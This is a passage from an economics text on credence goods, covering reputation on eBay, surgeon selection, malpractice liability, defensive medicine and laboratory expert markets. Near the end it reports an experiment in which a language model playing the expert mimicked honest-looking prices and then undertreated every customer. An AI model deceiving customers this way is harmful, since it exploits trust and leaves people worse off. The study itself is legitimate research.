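The formula also assumes that customers will certainly find out. Shapiro considers quality that buyers may fail to notice even after purchase, such as a product's safety features. If they have a chance *d* of learning the truth in any year, the yearly version of the premium rises from *c* × *r* to *c* × *r* / *d*. For the roofer, a 25% chance raises it from 200 to 800, and a 10% chance raises it to 2,000.

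Retirement is a harder problem. Klein and Leffler show that no premium can deter cheating if everyone knows which year will be a firm's last. The firm will cheat in that year, so customers won't pay for quality then. It therefore has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the start. This reasoning fails if the closing date is uncertain. But when defects take ten years to appear, a roofer who privately plans to retire within ten years can skimp now without losing any business. He may also be able to sell the firm at a price that includes its good name, because the buyer can't see the defects yet either.

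Minimum standards can reduce the premium by limiting how badly a seller can cheat. If a building inspector could enforce half of the roofer's care, the roofer would save only 1,000 by skimping, and every figure in the table would halve. Shapiro finds that the best standard bans some products that some people would like to buy. This hurts people who want a cheap roof but lowers the premium for those who want a good one. MacLeod surveyed ways of enforcing incomplete contracts and found that the efficiency of repeat purchase depends heavily on the kind of good. He concluded that performance pay or better law would do more in many situations.

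### What a good name is worth on eBay

The online marketplace eBay has given economists unusually good data on reputation. Buyers normally paid before the seller sent the goods, and few used escrow, although it was available. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative.

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment by one of its authors, an established postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000. He matched lots of vintage postcards in pairs and used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his own name and which to sell under one of seven new identities with no history. The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same information and service. In the 198 usable pairs, he sold 63% of the lots under his own name and 56% under the new identities. Buyers were willing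 to pay about 8.1% more when he used his own name, although the confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 19%.

The 8.1% is what a newcomer gives up by being unknown. A smaller second experiment came closer to measuring what a seller loses by cheating. Resnick and colleagues gave three of the new identities one or two negative ratings from fictitious buyers, who complained that the goods were not as described. They compared 35 pairs of lots and found that the complaints had no effect on what buyers would pay.

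Buyers had good reason to care about a seller's record. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating when the seller had no previous ratings of that kind, compared with 2.5% when the seller had exactly one. The second figure is based on only 7 bad sales out of 280, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Buyers may not have seen the complaints. At the time, eBay's auction pages showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. A seller with twelve good ratings and one bad one had a score of 11, and a buyer had to click through to see the breakdown.

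Negative ratings appear to matter more in Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, which followed eBay sellers over time. A typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. After ten weeks of such decline, weekly sales would be about a quarter of what they would have been with continued growth. According to Resnick and colleagues, a 2004 version of the study found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. This fits the explanation that buyers had overlooked the complaints.

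Cabral and Hortacsu did not assign the bad ratings at random, so a seller whose service was already getting worse might have lost customers anyway. They found that further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. An earlier version of the paper predicts this pattern, because sellers who have lost some of their reputation have less left to protect and make less effort. Just before leaving eBay, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some were probably cheating because they planned to leave, as Klein and Leffler would expect, but others may have been failing for reasons outside their control.

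### Unhappy buyers who say nothing

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings for only about 1% of sales, according to earlier research that Resnick and colleagues cite, and about half of buyers left a rating. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that buyers complained to eBay far more often than they left negative ratings. In 2017, Fradkin and colleagues reported a similar bias on the home-rental site Airbnb, where a fifth of the guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still rated the host favourably in public.

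One reason buyers withheld negative feedback was fear that the seller would retaliate. After eBay stopped sellers from retaliating, Saeedi observed an improvement in the marketplace's overall quality.

Nosko and Tadelis counted buyers' silence against a seller by measuring the share of all his sales that drew a positive rating. Two sellers with 100 sales and one negative rating each would look almost identical by the usual measure if the first had 80 positive ratings and the second had 60, because about 99% and 98% of their ratings would be positive. On the new measure, they would score 80% and 60%.

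Sellers could not see this score, which made it harder to manipulate. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, Nosko and Tadelis showed some eBay buyers more high-scoring sellers in their search results. Those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again.

The result also suggests that a bad seller does not bear all the losses from a bad sale. As Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) explains, a disappointed buyer may blame the site and leave it without rating the seller. Other sellers then lose a customer, while the bad seller's score stays the same. The site has more reason than any single seller to protect the site's reputation, and can do so by ranking bad sellers lower in search results.

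### Ratings that come too early

The eBay studies compare ratings with prices, sales, complaints and whether buyers came back. Most problems with a lot of postcards are obvious when the parcel arrives. An owner who rates a roofer on the day he finishes can judge whether he was punctual and swept up afterwards, but not whether the roof will leak in year four. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note in *Learning from Online Ratings* that nobody yet knows how many sales it takes for ratings to reveal what kind of seller someone is. Even a thousand ratings from the day of completion might not be enough to reveal whose work develops defects later.

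Early ratings would still be useful if punctual, tidy roofers also built sounder roofs, but harmful if they led roofers to spend less time on the flashing and more on sweeping up. To find out, researchers should compare ratings given at completion with repairs and insurance claims on the same roofs years later. Rating sites could also ask owners to rate the work again after five years, but even if every owner replied, the necessary premium would be about 1,300, slightly more than the 1,200 an owner should be willing to pay.

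### Sellers who return under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the same trade under another name. But on eBay, a seller with a bad score could register again and start from zero. A roofer can close one company and open another, and a software agent may be able to change its name even more easily.

If customers trusted newcomers as much as established sellers, a seller with a bad record could escape it by starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, study the convention that newcomers accept poor treatment until they have proved themselves. The convention is inefficient because honest newcomers suffer along with returning cheats. Yet Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation when many players meet at random, have finite lives, can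 change their identities and occasionally make mistakes.

Shapiro's newcomer must sell careful work at the price of careless work until buyers can judge its quality. If nobody can judge a roof for three years, a careful newcomer who builds 20 roofs a year at a loss of 2,000 each loses 40,000 a year for three years, and with a ten-year lag the losses last ten years. Few firms could survive this, so in trades where defects show late, established firms may face little new competition even if their work gets worse.

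An entry fee would let customers trust newcomers at once. To stop a roofer from skimping for three years and then buying a new name, the fee would have to match what he saved by skimping, which at 20 roofs a year comes to about 140,000, including interest. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees exclude people who would gain less than the fee from taking part, and a fee of this size would also exclude honest roofers who cannot raise the money.

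Friedman and Resnick also propose a free identifier that nobody can replace. They describe using encryption to limit each person to one name in a given market without revealing who he is. A public register that ties every roofing company to its owner would do much the same without the privacy. A roofer could still evade it by listing a relative as the owner.

### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

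Publishing outcomes can tempt sellers to improve their records by choosing easier customers. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication. It found that patients and hospitals became better matched, but doctors and hospitals also avoided severely ill patients. On balance, treatment cost more and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. It concluded that the reports did harm at least in the short run, which leaves open whether hospitals later improved enough to make up for it.

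A surgeon may be tempted to turn away the sickest patients to lower her death rate. In a simple example, 90 out of 100 patients have a 2% risk of dying after surgery. The other 10 are much sicker, with a 12% risk if she operates and a 20% risk if she does not. If she operates on everyone, her expected death rate is 3%. If she turns the 10 away, it falls to 2%, although her skill is the same and more of the 100 patients can be expected to die.

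The usual reply is risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's deaths with the number a formula predicts for patients like hers. It works to the extent that the formula captures the risks the surgeon sees. If the formula puts the risk of death for her 10 sickest patients at 8% when it is really 12%, it predicts 2.6 deaths across all her patients when she can expect 3. Treating those 10 makes her record look about 15% worse than it should, so she still has a reason to refuse them.

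Another reply is to count everyone who arrives at the hospital with the disease, whether or not a surgeon operates. In the example, turning away the 10 sickest patients would then raise the expected death rate from 3% to 3.8%. The hospital can no longer improve its record by refusing surgery, unless it can also send the patients elsewhere before anyone counts them. But the measure now reflects the work of many people, so a patient can learn less from it about any one surgeon.

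### Mechanics who avoid the right repair

Reputation can do harm even when the expert wants to help and cannot choose his customers. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) imagine a mechanic whose customers' cars need either a new engine or a tune-up. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each new customer sees which repairs the mechanic did on earlier cars, but not what those cars needed.

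Suppose half of all cars need new engines, a bad mechanic replaces every engine, and customers initially think there is a 20% chance that their mechanic is bad. That estimate rises to 33% after he replaces one engine, 50% after two in a row and 67% after three. Suppose also that customers stay away once it exceeds 50%. A good mechanic who has just replaced two engines will lose his business if he replaces a third, so he gives the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine. The next customer can work out that a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever is wrong with her car and a bad one will sell her an engine, so she stays away even at 50%.

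The problem then spreads to earlier customers. If nobody comes after two replacements, the mechanic will avoid doing a second one even when the car needs it, so a customer who arrives after the first has the same reason to stay away. Eventually even the first customer may not come. A mechanic who didn't care about his reputation would have done the right repair each time, and customers would have hired him.

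Ely and Välimäki show that long-term customers can avoid this loss. A company with a fleet of vans can accept a few doubtful repairs because it brings the mechanic enough work to learn what kind of mechanic he is. A motorist who visits only once gains nothing from what later customers learn.

Recording why the mechanic replaced each engine would also help. He could keep the old engines for an independent inspector, or photograph the damage before he started. Future customers could then judge him by whether each replacement was justified, and a good mechanic would no longer need to avoid replacing engines.

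## Malpractice liability: judging the conduct when the outcome is noisy

A surgeon who is judged by how many of her patients die has a reason to refuse the sickest. In a malpractice case, though, she can defend herself by showing that she treated the patient properly, even if he died. Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and a patient who sues for it must prove four things: that the surgeon owed him a duty of care, as she does to anyone she accepts as a patient; that she breached that duty by falling below the standard of care; that the breach caused his injury; and that the injury did him harm that money can compensate, such as pain or lost earnings.

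Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, illustrate the standard of care with a patient who reacts badly to a drug. The reaction was bad luck if he had never taken the drug before and the doctor had good reason to prescribe it, but the doctor was negligent if she prescribed it despite a known sensitivity. The patient is equally ill in both cases, so a court cannot tell from his illness whether the doctor was negligent.

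Malpractice law can in principle cover unnecessary treatment, which a warranty cannot, because the court examines the conduct. Removing a healthy appendix breaches the standard of care and does the patient some harm, even if he recovers perfectly. But a patient who feels well has no reason to sue.

### When careful treatment often fails

Suppose an operation fails 40% of the time if the surgeon is careful and 50% of the time if she is careless. A failure costs the patient 100,000. Care costs the surgeon 4,000 per operation and prevents 10,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking.

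Strict liability makes the surgeon pay for every failed operation, however well she operated, while a negligence rule makes her pay only if she was careless. The table gives her cost per operation if every patient whose operation fails sues and the court always judges her conduct correctly.

| Rule | Careful surgeon: care plus expected damages | Careless surgeon: expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 44,000 | 50,000 |
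| Negligence, with damages for every failure after careless surgery | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Negligence, with damages only if carelessness probably caused the failure | 4,000 | 0 |
| Negligence, with damages in proportion to the chance that it did | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Strict liability makes the surgeon careful, and the court doesn't have to judge her work. It also gives her a reason to avoid unnecessary operations, since she pays for failures she could not have prevented. But she must add 40,000 to her fee to cover those failures. If she can't charge that much, she will stop operating or choose healthier patients.

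Strict liability would burden some specialties far more than others. In the New York hospital records that Brennan and colleagues reviewed, treatment injured 16.1% of vascular surgery patients and 1.5% of obstetric patients. The share of injuries due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties, so the study gives no sign that vascular surgeons are more careless. Strict liability would still make them pay for about eleven times as many injuries per patient as obstetricians.

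The table's second rule gives the surgeon a much stronger incentive than strict liability, because the court has evidence about her work as well as the outcome. Under strict liability, she must stand to lose at least 40,000 per failure before care is worth its cost, whereas 8,000 is enough under the second rule.

The requirement to prove causation can eliminate this advantage. Of every 50 failures after careless surgery, 40 would have happened anyway, so the chance that carelessness caused any one of them is only 20%. Civil courts usually require proof that the breach more likely than not caused the injury. Unless other evidence, such as a scan showing a cut nerve, points to the cause, every patient loses and the surgeon saves 4,000 by being careless. Causation is easier to prove for a roof, because carelessness causes 40 of every 45 leaks after careless work.

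Some American courts instead compensate a patient for a lost chance of recovery. In the example, he receives 20% of his loss, or 20,000. The careless surgeon then expects to pay 10,000 per operation, which equals the harm her carelessness causes.

### How late a patient may sue

A limitation period gives patients a fixed time to sue. If it runs from the treatment, it may expire before they know that anything is wrong. Under a discovery rule, it starts only when they discover the injury and its likely cause, or reasonably should have. A statute of repose bars claims after a set time from the treatment, even if nobody could have found the injury sooner.

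In one case from Brennan and colleagues' study, a doctor examined only part of the bowel of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing and reassured him. Twenty-two months later the man entered hospital with colon cancer that had spread to his liver. If a two-year limit on suing ran from the examination, he would have two months left. With a discovery rule, he would probably have about two years. If the cancer had taken eight years to appear, a seven-year statute of repose would bar his claim in either case.

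Late discovery is common. Only about half of the injuries in the New York records were discovered during the hospital stay in which they occurred, and about a quarter had occurred during an earlier stay.

A cut-off also weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose the careless roofer's leaks are spread evenly over five years and he must pay 8,000 for each leak that appears before the cut-off. With a five-year cut-off, he expects to pay 3,600 per roof, well above the 2,000 he saves by skimping. With three years, he expects to pay 2,160, barely enough to deter skimping. With two years, he expects to pay only 1,440, so he skimps.

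There are nevertheless good reasons for a cut-off. Waiting can make the evidence in court worse, which never happens in the theory of deferred pay. Witnesses forget, hospitals discard records, and jurors may judge an old operation by today's methods. Insurers also need to know when they can stop holding money for old claims.

### How often the system gets it right

The most influential evidence on accuracy comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which began with Brennan and colleagues' random sample of more than 31,000 patients discharged from 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the files, and two doctors independently reviewed any suspicious ones for "adverse events", which were injuries caused by treatment rather than disease that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

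The doctors concluded that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event. They attributed 27.6% of these events to negligence, which amounts to 1% of all stays, or about 27,000 negligent injuries in the state that year. Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991), in a companion paper, found errors in the management of 58% of adverse events but attributed fewer than half of those to negligence, since a doctor can make a mistake and still meet the standard of care.

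Even trained reviewers struggled to agree on which records showed negligence. When a second team reviewed 318 of the records, one team found negligence in 13 and the other in 16, but only four records were on both lists. The teams agreed on 93% of the records overall, mainly because both found no negligence in most of them.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the sample to malpractice claims across the state. Of the 280 patients whom the reviewers considered negligently injured, eight had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 1.5% of negligently injured patients filed claims, with a confidence interval from zero to 3.2%. Most of the claims came from patients whose records had shown no negligent injury, in the reviewers' judgment. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* adds that the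 reviewers saw no evidence of any medical injury in 26 of 51 claims. The company insures doctors against malpractice, so it has an interest in the point, but the figure is consistent with what Localio and colleagues reported.

The system looks much better once a patient has made a claim. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The doctors spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and rated their confidence that a medical error had caused the injury. They found no injury in 3% of claims and no error in 37%.

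Patients received money in 73% of the claims where an error had caused injury, compared with 28% of those where the injury was not due to error. The rate rose steadily with the strength of the evidence of error, from 19% when reviewers saw little or none to 84% when they were virtually certain. Payments averaged about $522,000 for claims involving errors and $313,000 for those without. Overall, 73% of claims ended as the reviewers thought they should. Another 16% involved an error but went unpaid, and 10% were paid without an error.

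These figures may overstate how well the system works. The reviewers could see in the files how each case had ended, and a payment may have made them more inclined to find an error. They were also looking for medical error, which is close to legal negligence but not identical.

Judging claims accurately is slow and expensive. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and a third took six years or more. For every dollar of compensation, the two sides spent 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other administrative costs. The claims cost $449 million in total, and patients kept a little over half of that, assuming, as Studdert and colleagues did, that their lawyers took 35% of each payment.

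The two studies can be combined into a rough estimate. If 1.5% of negligently injured patients claim and 73% of them receive an average of $522,000, about one negligent injury in 90 leads to payment, and each costs the doctor's side about $6,000 in expected compensation. These figures are probably too low for serious injuries, since nearly half of the negligent injuries in New York healed within a month and were hardly worth suing over. The two studies also cover different years and places. But even if the true payment rate were several times higher, most negligent injuries would go uncompensated.

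### Patient safety after damage caps

Doctors who are so unlikely to pay may not respond much to the threat of liability. Frakes and Jena were surprised by how little direct evidence there was that malpractice law improves care. Much of the existing evidence comes from American states that capped damages for pain, suffering and other losses with no market price. A cap reduces the damages at stake without changing the standard of care that doctors must meet.

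*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied hospital safety after states capped malpractice damages. It compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, using billing records to count injuries that hospitals can often prevent. A 2020 version of the paper found that payouts per doctor fell by 31% after the caps, while preventable injuries rose by 16%, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022). The published article reports an increase in certain non-fatal injuries.

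Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed an early draft for the legal site Jotwell, when the estimated increase was 10% to 15%. The draft found that safety worsened gradually and that deaths did not rise, so earlier research that counted deaths soon after a cap might have missed the change. But only five states introduced caps, so some other change in their hospitals could be responsible, as Zabinski and Black acknowledged.

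Other studies give much less reason to believe in deterrence. Needleman describes a 2020 review by Mello and colleagues of 37 studies, most of which found no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care. Outside obstetrics, the reviewers thought there were too few studies to draw a conclusion. Needleman replies that many of the 37 studies were too small to detect an effect, and that all but one of those on legal reform leaned towards worse care when liability was weaker. Needleman's paper argues against California's cap, but it is right that small studies can easily miss a real effect. The agreement among the reform studies is some evidence of deterrence, though weaker if they drew on the same states and reforms.

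California set its cap at $250,000 in 1975 and did not adjust it for inflation. By late 2021, the cap would have had to be about $1.26 million to be worth as much, so it had lost about four fifths of its real value.

### Care that protects only the doctor

Liability can also lead doctors to do too much. Defensive medicine is treatment they choose mainly to reduce their legal risk. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* divides it into "assurance" behaviour, such as ordering extra tests, and "avoidance" behaviour, such as refusing risky patients.

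A test is wasteful if it costs more than it is worth to patients, whatever the doctor's motive for ordering it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a test her patient needs, as deterrence intends. But suppose a scan costs 500 and finds a dangerous disease in one patient in 1,000, saving him 100,000 of harm. The scan is worth 100 per patient on average, so a doctor should not order it routinely. If health insurance pays for it and she would face a lawsuit for missing the disease, she still has good reason to order it. Once most doctors do the same, the scan may become part of the standard of care, which makes a doctor who skips it easier to sue.

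To measure the waste, researchers need to compare similar patients who can and cannot sue. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) did this using the American military health system. Active-duty service members can sue over treatment in civilian hospitals but not in military ones, while their dependents can sue over treatment in either. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients in the two kinds of hospital and used the dependents to allow for other differences between the hospitals. They also studied base-hospital closures, which gave service members the right to sue by moving them into civilian care.

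By both methods, inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients in outcomes such as deaths and readmissions, which suggests that much of the extra care was wasteful.

That conclusion need not contradict Zabinski and Black, who found an increase in non-fatal injuries. A hospital could make more small mistakes without more patients dying or returning. The military setting is also unusual. Its patients are relatively young and healthy, and its doctors are more likely to be on salary, so extra tests may not raise their income. These doctors also treated dependents who could sue, and may have been equally cautious with everyone. If so, the full effect of liability on spending would be larger than 5%.

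Changing the burden of proof can have similar effects. In 2002 China's highest court reversed it in medical cases, making it easier for patients to sue. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* attributes defensive medicine and overtreatment at some hospitals to this change. It is a qualitative study of court judgments, so it cannot separate the rule's effect from Chinese hospitals' other reasons for overtreating.

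### Judges who know what happened

Judges and jurors in negligence cases must assess a decision by what the defendant knew at the time, but they already know how it turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can ignore the outcome, in an experiment about a city's precautions against a flood. Three quarters of the participants who judged beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened called the city negligent for not taking it. Instructions to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

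In the surgery example, suppose that hindsight leads jurors to find negligence in 30% of careful operations that fail, and that the surgeon must pay whenever they do. A careful surgeon then expects to pay 12,000 per operation. If a useless test costing 5,000 halves her chance of blame, it saves her 6,000 on average, so she will order it even if she has to pay for it herself. Hindsight bias gives careful doctors another reason to practise defensive medicine.

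Since warning jurors did not help, some lawyers have proposed hiding the outcome from them. A court could split the trial so that jurors decide whether the treatment was adequate before they learn what happened to the patient. This is awkward because the lawsuit itself suggests that something went wrong. It is easier to hide the outcome from an expert, who can review only the notes and scans made before the treatment decision. Written guidelines can also help, because they were written without knowledge of how this patient would fare.

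The medical evidence on hindsight is mixed. In the New York study, reviewers found negligence in 22% of the injuries that healed within a month and 51% of those that ended in death. Careless treatment may do more serious damage, but reviewers may also have judged care more harshly when the patient died. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, doctors won most of the trials. Patients won 43% of the verdicts in claims involving errors and 9% in claims without errors. Insurers tend to settle the claims they expect to lose, so these cases are not typical, but they don't suggest that courts routinely find careful doctors liable because a patient was harmed.

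### Defendants with too little to lose

Even a perfect judgment about the roofer's work is useless if he cannot pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A defendant is judgment-proof if the assets a court can seize would not cover the damages he may owe, as with the roofer who has only 3,000 to lose.

Negligence deters careless work by a roofer with limited assets somewhat better than strict liability does. Suppose courts can trace every leak and always recognise careful work. Under strict liability, the roofer needs assets of at least 5,000 before it is worth spending 2,000 on care, because he must pay for some leaks even if he is careful. Under negligence, he owes no damages if he is careful and is liable for 45% of roofs if he is careless, so he needs only about 4,450. A roofer with 4,700 would therefore be careful under negligence but careless under strict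 liability, while one with 3,000 would be careless under either rule.

He has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If he skimps, a policy that pays 8,000 per leak must cost about 3,600, but without insurance he expects to lose only 1,350. Most of the premium would pay to protect the owner, who might otherwise collect nothing.

A law can make the roofer buy liability insurance, which ensures that the owner receives the full 8,000. But the roofer then loses nothing when a roof leaks, so he has even less reason to be careful unless the insurer gives him one. Insurers commonly use a deductible, the part of each claim that the insured person pays himself. The roofer cannot pay more than 3,000, however, and with a deductible that high, skimping costs him 1,350 and still saves him 2,000.

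The insurer must therefore check the roofer's work or charge him more when he is careless. If it could always detect carelessness, it would charge a careless roofer 3,600 more than a careful one, and he would take care. If its inspector catches only half of careless jobs, the expected surcharge is 1,800, and he skimps. The inspector must catch at least 56% of careless jobs for him to take care.

Malpractice insurers rarely make careless doctors pay in this way. Engstrom notes that a doctor's claims record does not usually affect her premium, so even a successful claim may cost her little money, though it can still take up her time and damage her reputation. An insurer that sees mostly claims would find it hard to charge careless doctors more, since very few negligent injuries lead to claims and many claims involve no negligence. A hospital that pays its own doctors' claims has more evidence,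 because it can read their notes and watch them work.

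## Liability, verifiability and reputation in laboratory markets, with people and with language models

Courts and insurers seldom know for certain what a patient needed. In a laboratory market, the experimenters decide what each customer needs, so they can count every fraud. They can also change one rule at a time. Economists have run such markets with students and, more recently, with language models.

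### A market with big and small problems

In the standard game, a customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the expert can tell which, at no cost. Her major treatment costs her 6 and solves either problem, while her minor treatment costs her 2 and solves only a small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. She posts a price for each treatment, he decides whether to buy, and he must pay even if the treatment fails. If they do not trade, each gets 1.6.

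The expert can undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or overcharge by billing for the major treatment after giving the minor one. Liability prevents undertreatment by requiring her to solve the problem, and verifiability prevents overcharging because she can bill only for the treatment she gave.

Honest treatment costs 4 on average and produces 10, leaving 6 for the two of them to share. If she gives everyone the minor treatment, she solves only half of the problems, and trade leaves 5 − 2 = 3. That is less than the 3.2 they would have between them without trading.

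Suppose the expert cares only about money and the customer cannot go to anyone else. Without either rule, she gives the minor treatment and charges the higher of her two prices, *P*. He expects to gain 5 − *P*. Prices are whole numbers, so he buys only if *P* is 3 or less. At 3 she earns 1, which is less than 1.6, so the market collapses.

Under liability, the seller gives the right treatment, because overtreating would cost her 4 and bring in no extra revenue. She still charges the higher price every time. The customer gains 10 − *P* at price *P* and will pay up to 8, so she earns 8 − 4 = 4 on average and he gains 2.

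Under verifiability, she prefers the treatment with the larger markup. If her prices differ by 4, as her costs do, she earns the same from either treatment and gains nothing by cheating. The theory assumes she is then honest. She posts prices of 6 and 10, and on average he again gains 2 and she earns 4.

When four experts compete for four customers, prices fall and customers get most of the gain. Trade then becomes possible even without a rule, because an expert who undertreats two customers at a price of 3 earns 2.

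| Rule | Prices without competition | Customer's gain, expert's profit | Most likely prices with competition | Customer's gain, expert's profit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 1.6 and 1.6 | 3 for everyone | 2 and 1 |
| Liability | 8 for everyone | 2 and 4 | 5 for everyone | 5 and 1 |
| Verifiability | 6 minor, 10 major | 2 and 4 | 3 minor, 7 major | 5 and 1 |

In theory, then, the two rules are equally good.

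### What 936 students did

Dulleck and colleagues tested every combination of the two rules, with and without competition, and with and without a chance for experts to build a reputation. The 936 students played in groups of four experts and four customers for 16 rounds and earned an average of 14 euros. Where reputation was possible, customers could recognise an expert they had used before but could not see how that expert had treated anyone else.

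The table shows undertreatment as a share of big problems and overcharging as a share of small ones. Honest trade would earn the group more than no trade, and the "gain achieved" is the share of that extra income the group actually earned.

| | No competition, anonymous | No competition, reputation | Competition, anonymous | Competition, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule:** trade | 45% | 63% | 73% | 85% |
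| Undertreatment | 53% | 56% | 73% | 64% |
| Overcharging | 88% | 62% | 79% | 62% |
| Gain achieved | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| **Verifiability:** trade | 50% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| Undertreatment | 60% | 38% | 53% | 36% |
| Gain achieved | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| **Liability:** trade | 82% | 76% | 99% | 98% |
| Overcharging | 75% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| Gain achieved | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. In markets without competition or reputation, it raised trade from 45% to 82% and the gain achieved from 18% to 84%. Adding verifiability brought no further improvement.

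Under liability, experts still overcharged for three quarters of small problems. But overcharging only moves money from the customer to the expert, whereas undertreatment wastes the cost of the treatment and leaves the problem unsolved. Customers also paid more for the protection, with an average price of 7.77 under liability and 7.08 without a rule when there was no competition or reputation.

Customers without liability protection would have earned more by not buying. In the anonymous markets without competition, they earned about 1 a round, less than the 1.6 they were certain to get if they stayed out. They learned this slowly, partly because even the most dishonest expert fixes a small problem. After a successful treatment, 57% bought again in the next round, compared with 32% after being undertreated.

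The experts also behaved better than the theory predicted. Even with no rule, competition or reputation, 27% of them gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

### Why checking the bill helped so little

Verifiability should have led experts to set equal markups on both treatments, which removes the temptation to cheat. Without competition or reputation, only about 4% of their offers had equal markups. The most common offer, 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, looks fair because an honest expert and her customer would each gain 3 on average. However, it gives the expert a reason to undertreat, because she earns 4 from the minor treatment and only 2 from the major one.

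Equal markups did not guarantee honesty either. Experts who offered them under verifiability overtreated 40% of the customers with small problems. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs. Suppose an expert charges 4 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one, and earns 2 from either. If she treats a small problem correctly, the customer gains 6. If she overtreats him, he gains 2, as she does. An expert who resents earning less than her customer can therefore remove the difference at no cost to herself.

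Liability is less vulnerable to resentment. A liable expert can already charge the higher price for the minor treatment, so overtreating would cost her 4 and leave the customer no worse off.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier recommended that mechanics put replaced parts in the boot of the car so that customers could check the bill. After the experiment, they and Sutter concluded that this could not be an effective remedy. Their conclusion seems a little too strong for competitive markets, where the gain achieved was 34% with verifiability and 13% without it, or 46% and 14% if experts could also build a reputation. But even in competitive markets, experts undertreated between a third and a half of the big problems.

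### Reputation with nothing but private experience

In theory, reputation should make no difference in this game, because everyone knows it ends after round 16. This puts an expert in the same position as a firm with a known closing date.

Reputation made customers more trusting, although experts' behaviour improved little. With no rule and no competition, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Under verifiability, undertreatment was lower when customers could recognise experts, but without competition the difference was not statistically significant in a direct comparison.

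Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation worked well in a market for experience goods, whether customers knew only their own history or everyone's. Keeping each customer's experience private may therefore not explain why reputation had a weak effect in the credence-goods game. It may matter more that customers in the experience-goods experiments always discovered cheating. In the credence-goods game, an expert who gives everyone the minor treatment satisfies half of her customers, and a customer who recognises her may remember only a success.

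### When a language model plays the expert

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran the game with people, with a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and with both. Experts always competed and played only once under each rule, so they could not build a reputation. An expert who attracted no customers earned nothing, instead of 1.6.

When Claude played both experts and customers, no customer bought in any of the simulated markets without liability, and every customer bought in those with it. The result was the same whether the experts had instructions to maximise their own payoff, to be fair or to maximise the total payoff, or had no stated objective. Without liability, a customer could not see the expert's instructions and usually faced prices that would lose him money if the expert cheated.

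People trusted each other more. About 66% of customers bought from human experts with no rule or with verifiability, and nearly 80% under liability. Only 15% to 20% of the experts overcharged, far fewer than the 2011 results suggest. Human honesty evidently depends on the setting, so a comparison between people and models also depends on which people the researchers recruit.

Erlei then let people buy from Claude, which had instructions to maximise the payoff of the human expert it represented. With no rule, 44% to 50% of people bought, compared with 66% when the expert was a person. The difference disappeared under liability.

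One version of Claude also received 300 examples of customers' choices in the human market. Under verifiability, it copied people's equal markups and charged 4 and 8. Customers were as willing to buy from it as from people, but it gave all of them the minor treatment. They earned about 1.2 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out. The model had learned which prices attract customers without adopting the honesty that customers associated with those prices.

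### Seeing the model's instructions

In another experiment, Erlei let human experts decide whether to delegate their choice of prices and treatments to Claude. A large majority did, and more did so when they could choose its objective. The most popular objectives were to maximise the expert's own payoff and the total payoff of expert and customer. About a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness.

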